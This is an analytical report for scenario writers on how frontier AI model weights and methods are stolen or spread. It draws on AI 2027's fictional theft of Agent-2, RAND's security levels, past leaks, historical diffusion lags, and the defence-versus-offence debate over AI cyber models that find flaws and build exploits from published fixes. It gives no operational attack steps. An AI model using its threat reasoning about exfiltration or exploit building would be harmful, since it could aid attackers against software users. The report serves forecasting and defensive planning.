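*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, could develop superhuman AI by the end of 2027. Open-weight models have almost no role in the plot. In mid-2026, OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind, and China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The Chinese government begins to merge its companies' AI research, and its intelligence agencies step up their plans to steal OpenBrain's weights.

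The agencies think they can steal the weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders therefore have to decide when to try. OpenBrain's current model, Agent-1, could speed up China's research by nearly 50 per cent. A later model would be more valuable, but by then OpenBrain's security might be too strong.

In AI 2027, China waits before stealing OpenBrain's model weights. By January 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic progress, but the company doesn't release it. In February, China steals Agent-2's weights. A monitoring system detects the transfer, and OpenBrain alerts the White House.

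The American government adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and launches cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little damage because China has moved 40 per cent of its AI computing power to a guarded site with no outside connections. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan. By August, the American government has also tightened chip export controls, wiretapped OpenBrain's employees and asked the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centres.

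DeepCent is then two months behind OpenBrain instead of six. But it progresses at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has half as much computing power.

### Why no second theft follows

China steals neither of OpenBrain's next models, Agent-3 and Agent-4, though both are far more capable. The authors considered another theft a toss-up when they wrote the story, and decided against it partly because OpenBrain could quickly and cheaply limit how much data leaves its data centres. Copying Agent-3, a file of about 10 terabytes, would then take more than three months, and American intelligence would expect to notice the preparations. The authors also reasoned that China, only two or three months behind for most of 2027, had less to gain from another theft.

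Limits on outgoing data work best when the weight file is large. A researcher who commented on the scenario before its release later guessed that China would probably have stolen model weights again, partly because developers were moving towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning.

The argument that China had little left to gain is also weaker than it looks. Between June and August 2027, AI raises the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research from 10 times to 25 times the human-only pace. Two months at those speeds equals 20 to 50 months of ordinary progress, which would be well worth stealing.

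### Five levels of security

A scenario writer needs to judge whether a given thief could succeed. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the usual scale for this, drawing on interviews with experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers that a system can probably stop. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, lists the resources of each class of attacker.

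| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Attackers' budget | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Not stated |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Up to $10,000 | Not stated |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million | About 10 |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | Up to $10 million | About 100 |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion | About 1,000 |

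OpenBrain is at SL3 when China makes the theft a national priority, so the scale predicts that China will succeed. RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

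Repeated attempts also make theft more likely. Dean counts a system as secure at a given level if it has a 95 per cent chance of defeating an attempt by the corresponding class of attacker. If ten such attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

Developers' actual security levels are uncertain. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says this information isn't public and gives a personal estimate. Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2 in April 2025, assuming that about 1,000 employees could interact with the weights in their daily work. He thought Google might be at SL3. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly places most companies at SL2 or SL3.

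Estimates of the time needed to reach SL5 differ much more. Dean allows about 12 months from SL3, assuming a top-priority government effort. The forum post suggests that SL5 could take five years of research and development. On that estimate, a determined state would have a good chance of stealing every model in *AI 2027*, including those that OpenBrain builds after the American government steps in.

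Work on SL5 is at an early stage, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is only the first version of its detailed requirements. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to meet the level, which he helped define at RAND. Such a programme could slow the leader down. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that security against states would greatly slow both capabilities and safety research, whereas OpenBrain's limits on outgoing data slow it only a little. If the forum's critics are right about the slowdown, a theft could narrow the gap both by advancing the thief and by prompting the victim to adopt security that slows its research.

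### Known leaks and security lapses

RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The clear case is the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA. Meta was already sharing the weights with approved researchers, so better security in its own data centres wouldn't have protected the researchers' copies. The other case is a Mistral model, and the company's chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

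Security lapses at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 exposed things other than model weights. According to Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*, Anthropic accidentally exposed nearly 2,000 source-code files for about three hours, and OpenAI briefly let some customers select unreleased models. The October breach at Fireworks AI may have exposed weights, but Fireworks serves open models, whose weights are already public.

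None of these incidents resembles the theft of Agent-2, but the shortage of confirmed cases isn't strong evidence that states rarely try to steal weights or rarely succeed. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed knew of attacks by well-resourced states, and they said the vast majority had never become public.

### Stealing methods instead of models

In *AI 2027*, China also steals algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods OpenBrain uses to build its models. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had warned about such theft in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He accepted that losing GPT-4's weights would hardly matter and that the weights most worth protecting were those of future systems with human-level general ability. Although he thought those systems were a few years away, companies were already developing the methods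 for building them, so he wanted companies to protect their secrets immediately.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares the value of stolen weights and stolen training methods. Weights give the thief a working model at once. A method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, but only if the thief has enough chips, data and skilled staff to use it. In *AI 2027*, Russia regularly steals American secrets but gets little from them because it has no major AI project of its own. A method can also lose its value within weeks if other developers discover it independently.

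Secrets are harder to guard than weights because they can be much smaller. Dean compares a leak of 1 kilobyte of important text with the theft of a 2-terabyte model. An employee could memorise the text and take it to a competitor. Dean says the model is about a million times larger, but his figures imply two billion.

Restricting access helps less than we might expect. Dean assumes the share of employees with access who are leaking to the other side peaks at 1 per cent, and that OpenBrain cuts the number with access to about 200 in 2027. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leaker among the 200 would still be 87 per cent. Anyone writing a scenario in which a company secures its weights should therefore state separately whether it has secured its methods.

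### What a stolen model is worth over time

Suppose a country is six months behind the leader and steals the leader's newest model. Its lag falls to zero that day. If it then improves the model at a fraction r of the leader's pace, its lag after t months is

lag = (1 − r) × t

The lag stops growing at six months if the country's own research programme continues and stays six months behind, as it was before the theft.

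| Months after the theft | Lag if the thief can't improve the model (r = 0) | Lag at half the leader's pace (r = 0.5) | Lag at the leader's pace (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 months | 0 months | 0 months |
| 3 | 3 months | 1.5 months | 0 months |
| 6 | 6 months | 3 months | 0 months |
| 12 | 6 months | 6 months | 0 months |

A thief that can only run the stolen model gets a one-time gain of six months, because its own researchers would have built an equally good model in that time. If they work at half the leader's pace, the advantage lasts a year. It becomes permanent only if the thief can match the leader's pace from then on, perhaps because the stolen model speeds up its research or because it has stolen methods too.

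Any delay in getting the model to work uses up part of the gain. If installation takes two months, a thief that can't improve the model has only four months before its own programme catches up.

The plot of *AI 2027* roughly fits this calculation. Six months at half OpenBrain's pace should leave DeepCent three months behind in August, but *AI 2027* puts it two months behind. The difference makes sense because OpenBrain makes more progress each month than the month before, so it passed DeepCent's August position more recently than it would have at a steady pace. The lag in months can therefore shrink while the difference in capability grows.

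How fast a thief can put stolen weights to use depends heavily on its chips. RAND cites an estimate that generating a thousand tokens cost less than half a cent in 2024, so a thief who wants a model's help with a few cyberattacks doesn't need a large data centre. Automating research takes far more computing power. In AI 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 at once, and a country without enough chips couldn't do the same with stolen weights. A theft could therefore greatly increase the danger of misuse while barely changing the race between countries.

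### Questions for reviewing a theft scene

Five questions show how much a scenario's theft should change the rest of the story. Agent-2 and LLaMA give very different answers.

| Question | Agent-2 in *AI 2027* | LLaMA in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes the model? | The Chinese state | Unknown; a 4chan user posts the link |
| What exactly do they take? | Weights, with methods stolen separately | Weights and the files needed to run them |
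| How soon can they use it? | DeepCent starts work at once and has deployed it by August | Within days |
| Does the developer detect it? | Yes, during the transfer | The post is public |
| Does it spread further? | No | Yes, to anyone who downloads it |

Whether the victim detects the theft can change the plot most. OpenBrain notices the theft immediately, and the American response makes another theft much harder. But RAND warns that most long-running intrusions by skilled attackers go undiscovered for years. If OpenBrain had noticed nothing, it would have had less reason to limit outgoing data, and China might have copied each new model. A thief that secretly copied the leader's latest model every three months would never be more than three months behind, even if it couldn't improve the models itself.

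A reviewer should also check what the scenario assumes about the thief's own security. China has good reason to keep Agent-2 to itself, but its copy gives other spies and dissatisfied insiders a second target. If one of them published the weights in August 2027, the public would get Agent-2 about seven months after OpenBrain first had it, and neither government could take it back.

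## Setting a speed from earlier technologies

The seven-month delay in that example comes from a story. To judge whether it is realistic, a scenario writer can look at how quickly earlier technologies spread. Forecasters call this reference-class reasoning. The writer chooses past cases that resemble the new one in relevant ways, takes the range of their lags, and adjusts it for known differences.

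For AI, the most relevant features are:

- the cost of making a copy
- the equipment and skill a newcomer needs
- how much the first developer keeps secret
- how tightly governments control the technology
- whether anyone gains by publishing it

The writer also has to decide what is spreading. It may be knowledge of how something works, a finished artefact such as a program, the ability to build another one, or use. Each can have a very different lag, even for the same technology. In August 1945, less than a month after the first nuclear test, the US government published the Smyth Report, which described the basic physics of the bomb and how the project had been organised. Other governments had that knowledge almost at once, but none could build a bomb for another four years.

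### Building an equivalent

The United States tested the first nuclear weapon in July 1945. The Soviet Union followed in August 1949, Britain in October 1952, France in February 1960 and China in October 1964, about 4, 7, 15 and 19 years later. The hardest part was producing plutonium or enriched uranium, which required enormous industrial plants. The Soviet Union needed four years even though spies had given it details of the American design.

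These lags include the time before each government decided to build a bomb. Britain decided in January 1947, so its programme took less than six years. The list also leaves out every country that tried and gave up, so it makes nuclear weapons look easier to replicate than they were.

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in May 2020 without publishing its weights, is a closer match for today's AI. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities study by Ben Cottier, traces how other developers caught up with it. Google's laboratory DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months but did not announce it for another year. Meta took 23 months to release OPT-175B, a deliberate replication that scored about 2 per cent lower than GPT-3 on average. Even then, Meta gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. In mid-November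 2022, Cottier was still 90 per cent confident that nobody could immediately download a model clearly better than GPT-3.

The cost of computing power held up most developers, as did, to a lesser extent, a shortage of people who had trained such large models. Cottier estimated that the computing for GPT-3 cost $49 million, including experiments and failed runs, and that OPT-175B cost $6 million two years later. Both figures are rough, and the plausible range for GPT-3 is $15 million to $130 million. Google and DeepMind already had the money and the staff, but Cottier thinks they hadn't realised how useful such a model would be until OpenAI demonstrated one. Every large developer now knows this, so replication probably takes less time today than it did for GPT-3.

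Image generation spread much faster. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, on 6 April 2022 and admitted users gradually from a waiting list. On 22 August, the start-up Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which made broadly comparable pictures and ran on a consumer graphics card. The public could therefore download Stable Diffusion before OpenAI dropped the DALL-E 2 waiting list in late September.

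The interval of four and a half months mostly reflects how far apart two parallel projects were in their progress, not how long it takes to copy a model like DALL-E 2. The researchers behind Stable Diffusion had published their main method in December 2021, before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. Any lag between two product launches can mislead in this way.

### Obtaining finished software

The US National Security Agency developed EternalBlue, a program that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it on 14 April 2017. Four weeks later, on 12 May, other attackers used it to spread WannaCry, which locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded payment. These attackers had a finished tool, so they didn't have to find the flaw or work out how to exploit it. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations still hadn't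 installed it by May.

The four weeks run from the leak. The agency had reportedly used EternalBlue for years by then, so the lag from its development was far longer. A scenario writer who uses the four-week figure should therefore count from the date a model's weights become public, not from the end of its training.

During the 1990s, the United States tried to stop strong encryption software from spreading by restricting exports. Giacomello suggests 5 June 1991 as a starting point for the dispute, when the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, the first popular program to use public-key encryption. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) says that by 1999, researchers at George Washington University had collected information on 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The researchers' own report, *Growing Development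 of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), found that development was still expanding to more countries.

The Clinton administration announced in September 1999 that it would allow encryption exports with keys of any length, with some exceptions, and issued the rules in January 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes controls that remained, including reviews before sale and licences for selling strong encryption to foreign governments.

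The export controls failed to keep the ability to build encryption inside the United States, because a programmer abroad needed only published mathematics and an ordinary computer. But they may have delayed its use. For most of the 1990s, people could obtain strong encryption but seldom used it. GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by a coalition of civil liberties groups, still called export controls the most powerful obstacle to the free flow of encryption. Privacy International's *Fighting the global crypto wars* adds that encryption did not become part of the early internet even though governments had lost the argument.

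### Adoption across whole countries

The longest lags come from economic studies of when countries start using a technology. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) examined 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Newer technologies spread faster. Comin and Hobijn had no record of when each country first used each technology, so they inferred the date from how its use later grew. In their 2008 draft, which put the average at 47 years, this method gave plausible and precise results for about two-thirds of the country-technology pairs.

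In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the data to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and renewable energy, in 139 countries. The average lag was 41 years, but it ranged from 117 years for mechanical spindles to 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G networks. The choice of starting date explains some of this variation. They date the electric car from a 1973 General Motors prototype, giving a lag of 37 years. Dating modern AI from the first neural networks, in the 1950s, would give a similarly long and unhelpful figure.

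The paper also supports choosing cases by type of technology. Differences between technologies alone account for 58 per cent of the variation in lags, and differences between countries alone for 28 per cent. A scenario writer estimating when Brazil will use a new AI system would therefore do better to start with similar technologies than with everything Brazil has adopted.

| Case | Start | End | Lag | What spread |
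|---|---|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue | Public leak, April 2017 | WannaCry, May 2017 | 4 weeks | Use of a finished program |
| Image generation | DALL-E 2 announced, April 2022 | Stable Diffusion published, August 2022 | 4.5 months | Ability to build, then a finished model |
| GPT-3 to Gopher | GPT-3 described, May 2020 | DeepMind has a better model, December 2020 | 7 months | Ability to build |
| GPT-3 to OPT-175B | GPT-3 described, May 2020 | Meta shares weights with researchers, May 2022 | 23 months | Ability to build, then a finished model |
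| Encryption | PGP released, 1991 | 805 foreign products counted, 1999 | Up to 8 years | Ability to build |
| Nuclear weapons | First American test, 1945 | Four more countries test, 1949 to 1964 | 4 to 19 years | Ability to build |
| Comin and Hobijn's 15 technologies | Invention | A country adopts the technology | 45 years on average | Use |

The longest lag in the table is nearly 600 times the shortest. An average of the seven lags would be meaningless because they measure different things. Two experts may disagree about whether AI will spread in weeks or decades because they are thinking of different rows.

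### Why possession and effective use come apart

The political scientist Michael Horowitz explains part of this difference with his adoption-capacity theory, which holds that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much money it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he illustrates the second factor with the aircraft carrier. Britain invented it in 1918, but its navy was the best in the world at using battleships and saw carriers mainly as a way to launch spotter planes for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union spent decades trying to do the same and failed.

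Horowitz expected trained AI software to spread more easily than hardware, especially if commercial companies developed it. But publishing a model only spares others the cost of developing it. An army that wants AI to coordinate a battle still has to retrain its officers and change whom it promotes. By contrast, software that sorts drone footage fits into existing jobs, which is why he thought the American military would find its Project Maven system relatively easy to adopt. It declined to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from carriers and land on them by itself, which Horowitz blamed on bureaucratic resistance. By this reasoning, a small criminal group may use a published model effectively sooner than a large ministry with far more money.

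The theory is better at identifying organisations that will struggle than at predicting a delay in months. Horowitz used a terrorist group's age to measure its flexibility, but critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a scholarly forum on international security, argued that size was a better measure. A scenario writer can't calculate flexibility for a future case if scholars can't agree on how to measure it in past ones.

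Jeffrey Ding applies a similar distinction to whole economies. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024), he argues that analysts pay too much attention to which country invents something and too little to how widely countries use it. He calls the ability to put inventions to wide use "diffusion capacity", although it concerns adoption. His example in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) is the Soviet Union between 1950 and 1970, which launched the first satellite and came to spend a larger share of its income on research than the United States did. Yet one comparison of countries across nine fields ranked it first for pioneering innovations and last for adopting them throughout the economy.

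Ding sees the same weakness in China. It ranked 83rd on an index of access to and use of digital technology, 67 places behind the United States. He also counted 29 Chinese universities able to train average AI engineers in 2020 and 2021, compared with 159 American ones. This evidence predates the current generation of AI models, and China could have improved a great deal since then. His test for universities was also crude, since a university needed only one researcher who had published at least one paper at a leading AI conference.

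Recent data on mobile networks also give some reason to doubt that a country's past record will hold for AI. Fink and colleagues found that developing economies used technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones overall, but 35 per cent more intensively for 4G. However, the 4G data count everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) found that poor countries had been catching up in how soon they adopt a technology but falling further behind in how widely they eventually use it. An open-weight model could follow the same pattern, arriving everywhere on the same day but making much more difference in some countries than in others.

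### Two ranges for AI

A scenario writer can use these cases to estimate two lags, one for running a published model and one for building an equal model.

For running a published model, the delay is the time from the release of the weights until a skilled outside group has the model working. EternalBlue gives a figure of four weeks, but it is famous because attackers used it so quickly, so a typical leaked tool probably takes longer. Cottier estimated that an excellent computer science graduate with some relevant training would need three months to get BLOOM, an open model about the size of GPT-3, running independently. Once it was running, the computing would cost about $240 a day. The two figures give a range of one to three months.

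People have been faster than that since 2023, when enthusiasts were running LLaMA within days of its leak. Free programs now do most of the installation, so the lower end of the range should fall to a few days. The upper end is still reasonable for very large models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, would fill about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight, so a user needs many data-centre chips and someone who knows how to make them work together.

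The time to build an equal model runs from when a developer reveals a closed model to when someone else has a comparable one. The three AI cases took 4.5, 7 and 23 months, or roughly 4 to 24. Nuclear weapons don't belong in this class, because governments controlled the whole field and no company could profit by publishing a design.

| | Running a published model | Building an equal model |
|---|---|---|
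| Closest past cases | EternalBlue; Cottier's estimate for BLOOM | Stable Diffusion; Gopher; OPT-175B |
| Range from those cases | 1 to 3 months | 4 to 24 months |
| Observed since 2023 | Days for LLaMA | About 3 to 8 months for open-weight models |
| Adjusted range | A few days to 3 months | 3 to 24 months, most likely about 6 |

The observed lags for building an equal model are near the fast end of the historical range or just below it. They may overstate the time needed to build one, because an open-weight lag also includes the wait for a developer willing to publish. A forecaster who relied on OPT-175B alone in early 2023 would have expected a lag of nearly two years and been badly wrong. By then, more companies had the chips and staff to train large models, and they could learn from a closed model's outputs. Cottier had already written in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*,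 another part of his study, that he expected his conclusions about how models spread to change for future frontier systems.

Recent measurements should set the most likely value because they come from the technology itself. The older cases are more useful for setting the slow end of the range. A 24-month lag has a precedent from a period when few developers could afford to train a large model and the leading ones kept their weights private. Both conditions could return.

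Adding the two lags gives a date for a scenario. In the earlier example of a closed model for long cyberattacks, released in December 2026, the open-weight equivalent appears in July 2027, and skilled groups have it running between July and October. If the open-weight equivalent lags by 24 months instead, it appears in December 2028. A hospital or an army could take years longer to use the model well.

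### Where the comparison with AI fails

The main difference between AI and most earlier technologies is that a file costs almost nothing to copy. A country that wanted a thousand tractors had to build or buy each one. Economists often describe the spread of such goods with an S-shaped curve, which Fink and colleagues trace to a 1957 study of hybrid corn in the United States. The share of potential users who have adopted the technology by time t is

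share(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where K is the share that eventually adopts it, r is the speed and m is the date when adoption reaches half of K. Growth is slow at first, speeds up as people learn from earlier users, and levels off when few are left to join.

The number of people able to run a published model jumps on the day of release from a few employees to everyone with suitable hardware. A scenario that applies an S-curve to access will therefore place the danger from skilled attackers too late, though an S-curve may still describe how many people go on to use the model.

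How easily a technology can be copied also affects which precedent fits a government's attempt to control it. Weights resemble encryption software, because a single copy abroad can supply everyone. The chips needed to train a frontier model are more like enriched uranium, because only a few companies can make the best ones and a state can monitor the factories. But companies sell millions of AI chips for ordinary business, and customers abroad can rent them without importing them. Even well-enforced chip controls will therefore probably delay rivals by less than the 4 to 19 years in the nuclear case.

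AI also differs from nuclear weapons in how quickly an old capability loses its value. China became a nuclear power when it tested a bomb in 1964, even though the United States had tested one 19 years earlier. A company that matched GPT-3 after 19 years would gain no competitive advantage from it. However, an old model that can help design a pathogen remains just as dangerous unless defences have improved.

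## Mass access and misuse: two opposed stories and the evidence

The debate about giving everyone access to powerful AI is mainly about whether defences will improve in time. Some writers expect disaster because a few people will always want to cause one. Others expect defenders to cope, provided they get some warning and can use the same technology.

### Why a few attackers may be enough

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones do some harm, and a black ball is one that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, and Bostrom attributes this more to luck than to caution.

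Bostrom's best-known example is "easy nukes". He imagines that physics had turned out differently and anyone could build a nuclear explosive at home from ordinary materials instead of plutonium or enriched uranium. Almost nobody would want to use one, but governments couldn't watch every home, and a handful of people could destroy city after city.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

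- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Wide access matters in this argument because a very rare motive is likely to turn up somewhere in a large group. Suppose one person in a million would use such a weapon. The chance that a group of N people includes at least one of them is

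1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N

This probability is about 0.1 per cent for a thousand people, 63 per cent for a million and over 99.99 per cent for ten million. A model that is fairly safe with a thousand laboratory employees could therefore be disastrous if ten million people could run it.

Bostrom considers two general solutions: much stronger global governance, and policing good enough to stop almost any individual. Such policing might require constant surveillance of everyone. He acknowledges that both solutions could enable tyranny. He doesn't claim to have proved the hypothesis.

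The example of easy nukes assumes that no defence is possible. If defences stop 99 per cent of attempts and each willing attacker tries once, the chance that at least one person in a population of ten million succeeds falls from near certainty to about 10 per cent. How well this argument applies to AI therefore depends on what defenders can do against each kind of attack.

### Why society may be able to adapt

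In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes "d/acc", usually read as defensive acceleration. Developers would prioritise and speed up work on technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. Buterin prefers this to relying on one powerful authority, because a defence that people control themselves also protects them from that authority.

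In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that only a few companies can afford a new capability at first, but the cost of replicating it then falls. Keeping it from everyone else would therefore require ever more intrusive controls. She would use the adaptation buffer, the period before the capability becomes widely available, to prepare for its spread.

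The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is selling shoes or running a scam, so they would put the main defences outside the model, for example in email filters. They also warn that restricting AI to a few companies can make society more fragile, because people who rely on the restriction may have no other defences ready if a model leaks.

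Each proposal depends on a condition that a scenario writer can check. Buterin's works only if effective defences exist, Toner's only if the buffer is long enough, and Narayanan and Kapoor's only if the people outside AI companies act. All three conditions can hold for a flaw in a web browser, but none holds for easy nukes.

### More AI can first help attackers and then defenders

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that a technology may not permanently favour attackers or defenders, because growing investment by both sides can help attackers at first and defenders later. One of their examples is the search for software flaws.

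A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds each flaw with probability p, and defenders fix everything they find. Attackers then have, on average, this many flaws that still work:

100 × p × (1 − p)

If a program has 100 flaws and attackers and defenders each find 10 per cent of them independently, attackers will have, on average, nine that defenders missed. If each side finds 50 per cent, attackers will have 25, and at 99 per cent they will have about one. Better tools for both sides therefore make attackers stronger until each side finds half the flaws, and weaker after that.

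But an attacker may need only one flaw. Even when both sides find 99 per cent of the flaws, the attacker has a 63 per cent chance of having at least one that still works. That chance falls below 10 per cent only when both sides find 99.9 per cent. The calculation assumes that defenders install every fix immediately and that programmers add no new flaws, so real defenders will take longer to benefit.

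### Comparing the risk with what attackers can already do

Evidence that a criminal used an open-weight model doesn't show that the model made the crime possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), therefore propose measuring marginal risk, the additional risk compared with what people could already do with closed models or older tools such as search engines. An analyst would take six steps:

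1. Describe the threat.
2. Estimate the risk without open models.
3. Identify the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Most of the earlier misuse studies they reviewed skipped at least one of these steps.

For a scenario that covers several years, a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, will better show the accumulated risk from open-weight models. If analysts instead compare each new model with the one published three months earlier, each may add very little, even though ten such releases together add a great deal.

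### Calculating the time left

People who disagree about wide access can often settle part of the argument with one quantity:

time left = open-weight lag − (time to find flaws + time to fix them + time to install the fixes)

If the result is positive, defenders finish before an equally capable open-weight model appears. If it is negative, users remain exposed for that length of time. The formula assumes that defenders can use the closed model from the day the lag begins, and each month they wait for access leaves them one month less to prepare. AISI likewise describes its measured cyber lag as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed systems.

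With a lag of six months, the answer depends on the system:

| | Web browser with automatic updates | Hospital equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find flaws | 0.5 months | 0.5 months |
| Time to write and test fixes | 3 months | 3 months |
| Time to install them | 0.5 months | 12 months |
| Total | 4 months | 15.5 months |
| Time left | 2 months | −9.5 months |

The two weeks for finding flaws come from Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.6 discovered 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in that time. More capable models have since found many more, so two weeks is enough for a first search but not a complete one. Three months is how long researchers usually give a software maker to fix a flaw before they publish it, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*.

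The installation times are assumptions. Browsers update themselves, but hospital equipment can't always do so. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that technical staff often have to test a fix to make sure it won't crash the system, and that many fixes require downtime. Some people are slow to update even their browsers, and Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) mentions that the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect them.

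In this example, any owner who needs more than two and a half months to install a fix runs out of time. A four-month lag, the lower end of AISI's range, would leave the browser no margin. The hospital would need a lag of 15.5 months, far outside the present range, so it should rely on other measures such as disconnecting vulnerable equipment and keeping backups.

AI can shorten some stages more than others. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes a future in which organisations use AI agents to find and fix flaws in the software they run, without waiting for the manufacturer. That would shorten the stage in the second row of the table. But installation is already the longest stage for the hospital, and the programmer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, expects it to remain the hard part.

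### What defenders did with their head start

Claude Mythos Preview provides a real test of an adaptation buffer. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that participants found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, and on one test that model produced working attacks nearly as often as Mythos Preview. By that measure, defenders had a head start of four to five months.

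Mozilla used the time to fix security bugs. After getting access to Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

But Mozilla hadn't found everything. On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. According to CNA, OpenAI says its researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity. Some may have been introduced recently, since Firefox's code keeps changing. Still, the search for flaws in Firefox had not yet reached the stage Garfinkel and Dafoe describe, where attackers have almost nothing left to find.

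The model also developed working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes. Finding flaws this quickly shifts the delay to the maintainers, who must check each fix, and then to everyone who runs Linux.

OpenAI offers its cyber models in tiers. It rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework, and gave it first to a few vetted customers, with plans to add more over several weeks. On the same day, it opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to every customer in its programme for authorised attack testing. Anthropic has been more restrictive with Mythos Preview, which was still not generally available in November, as Ding and Anderson note.

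If open-weight models lag by five months on narrow cyber tasks, as this report assumes, an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Cyber would appear in April 2027. It could come later, because rivals can't easily distil a model they can't query. Either way, the fixes need to be in place before it appears. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries issued a call to action over AI threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could restrict powerful hacking capabilities to well-intentioned users.

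### How a published fix can help attackers

Publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw is, a risk the time-left formula leaves out. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built 8 working attacks from 18 recent Firefox fixes and another 8 from 21 fixes for the core of Microsoft Windows. Few outsiders had access to the model at the time.

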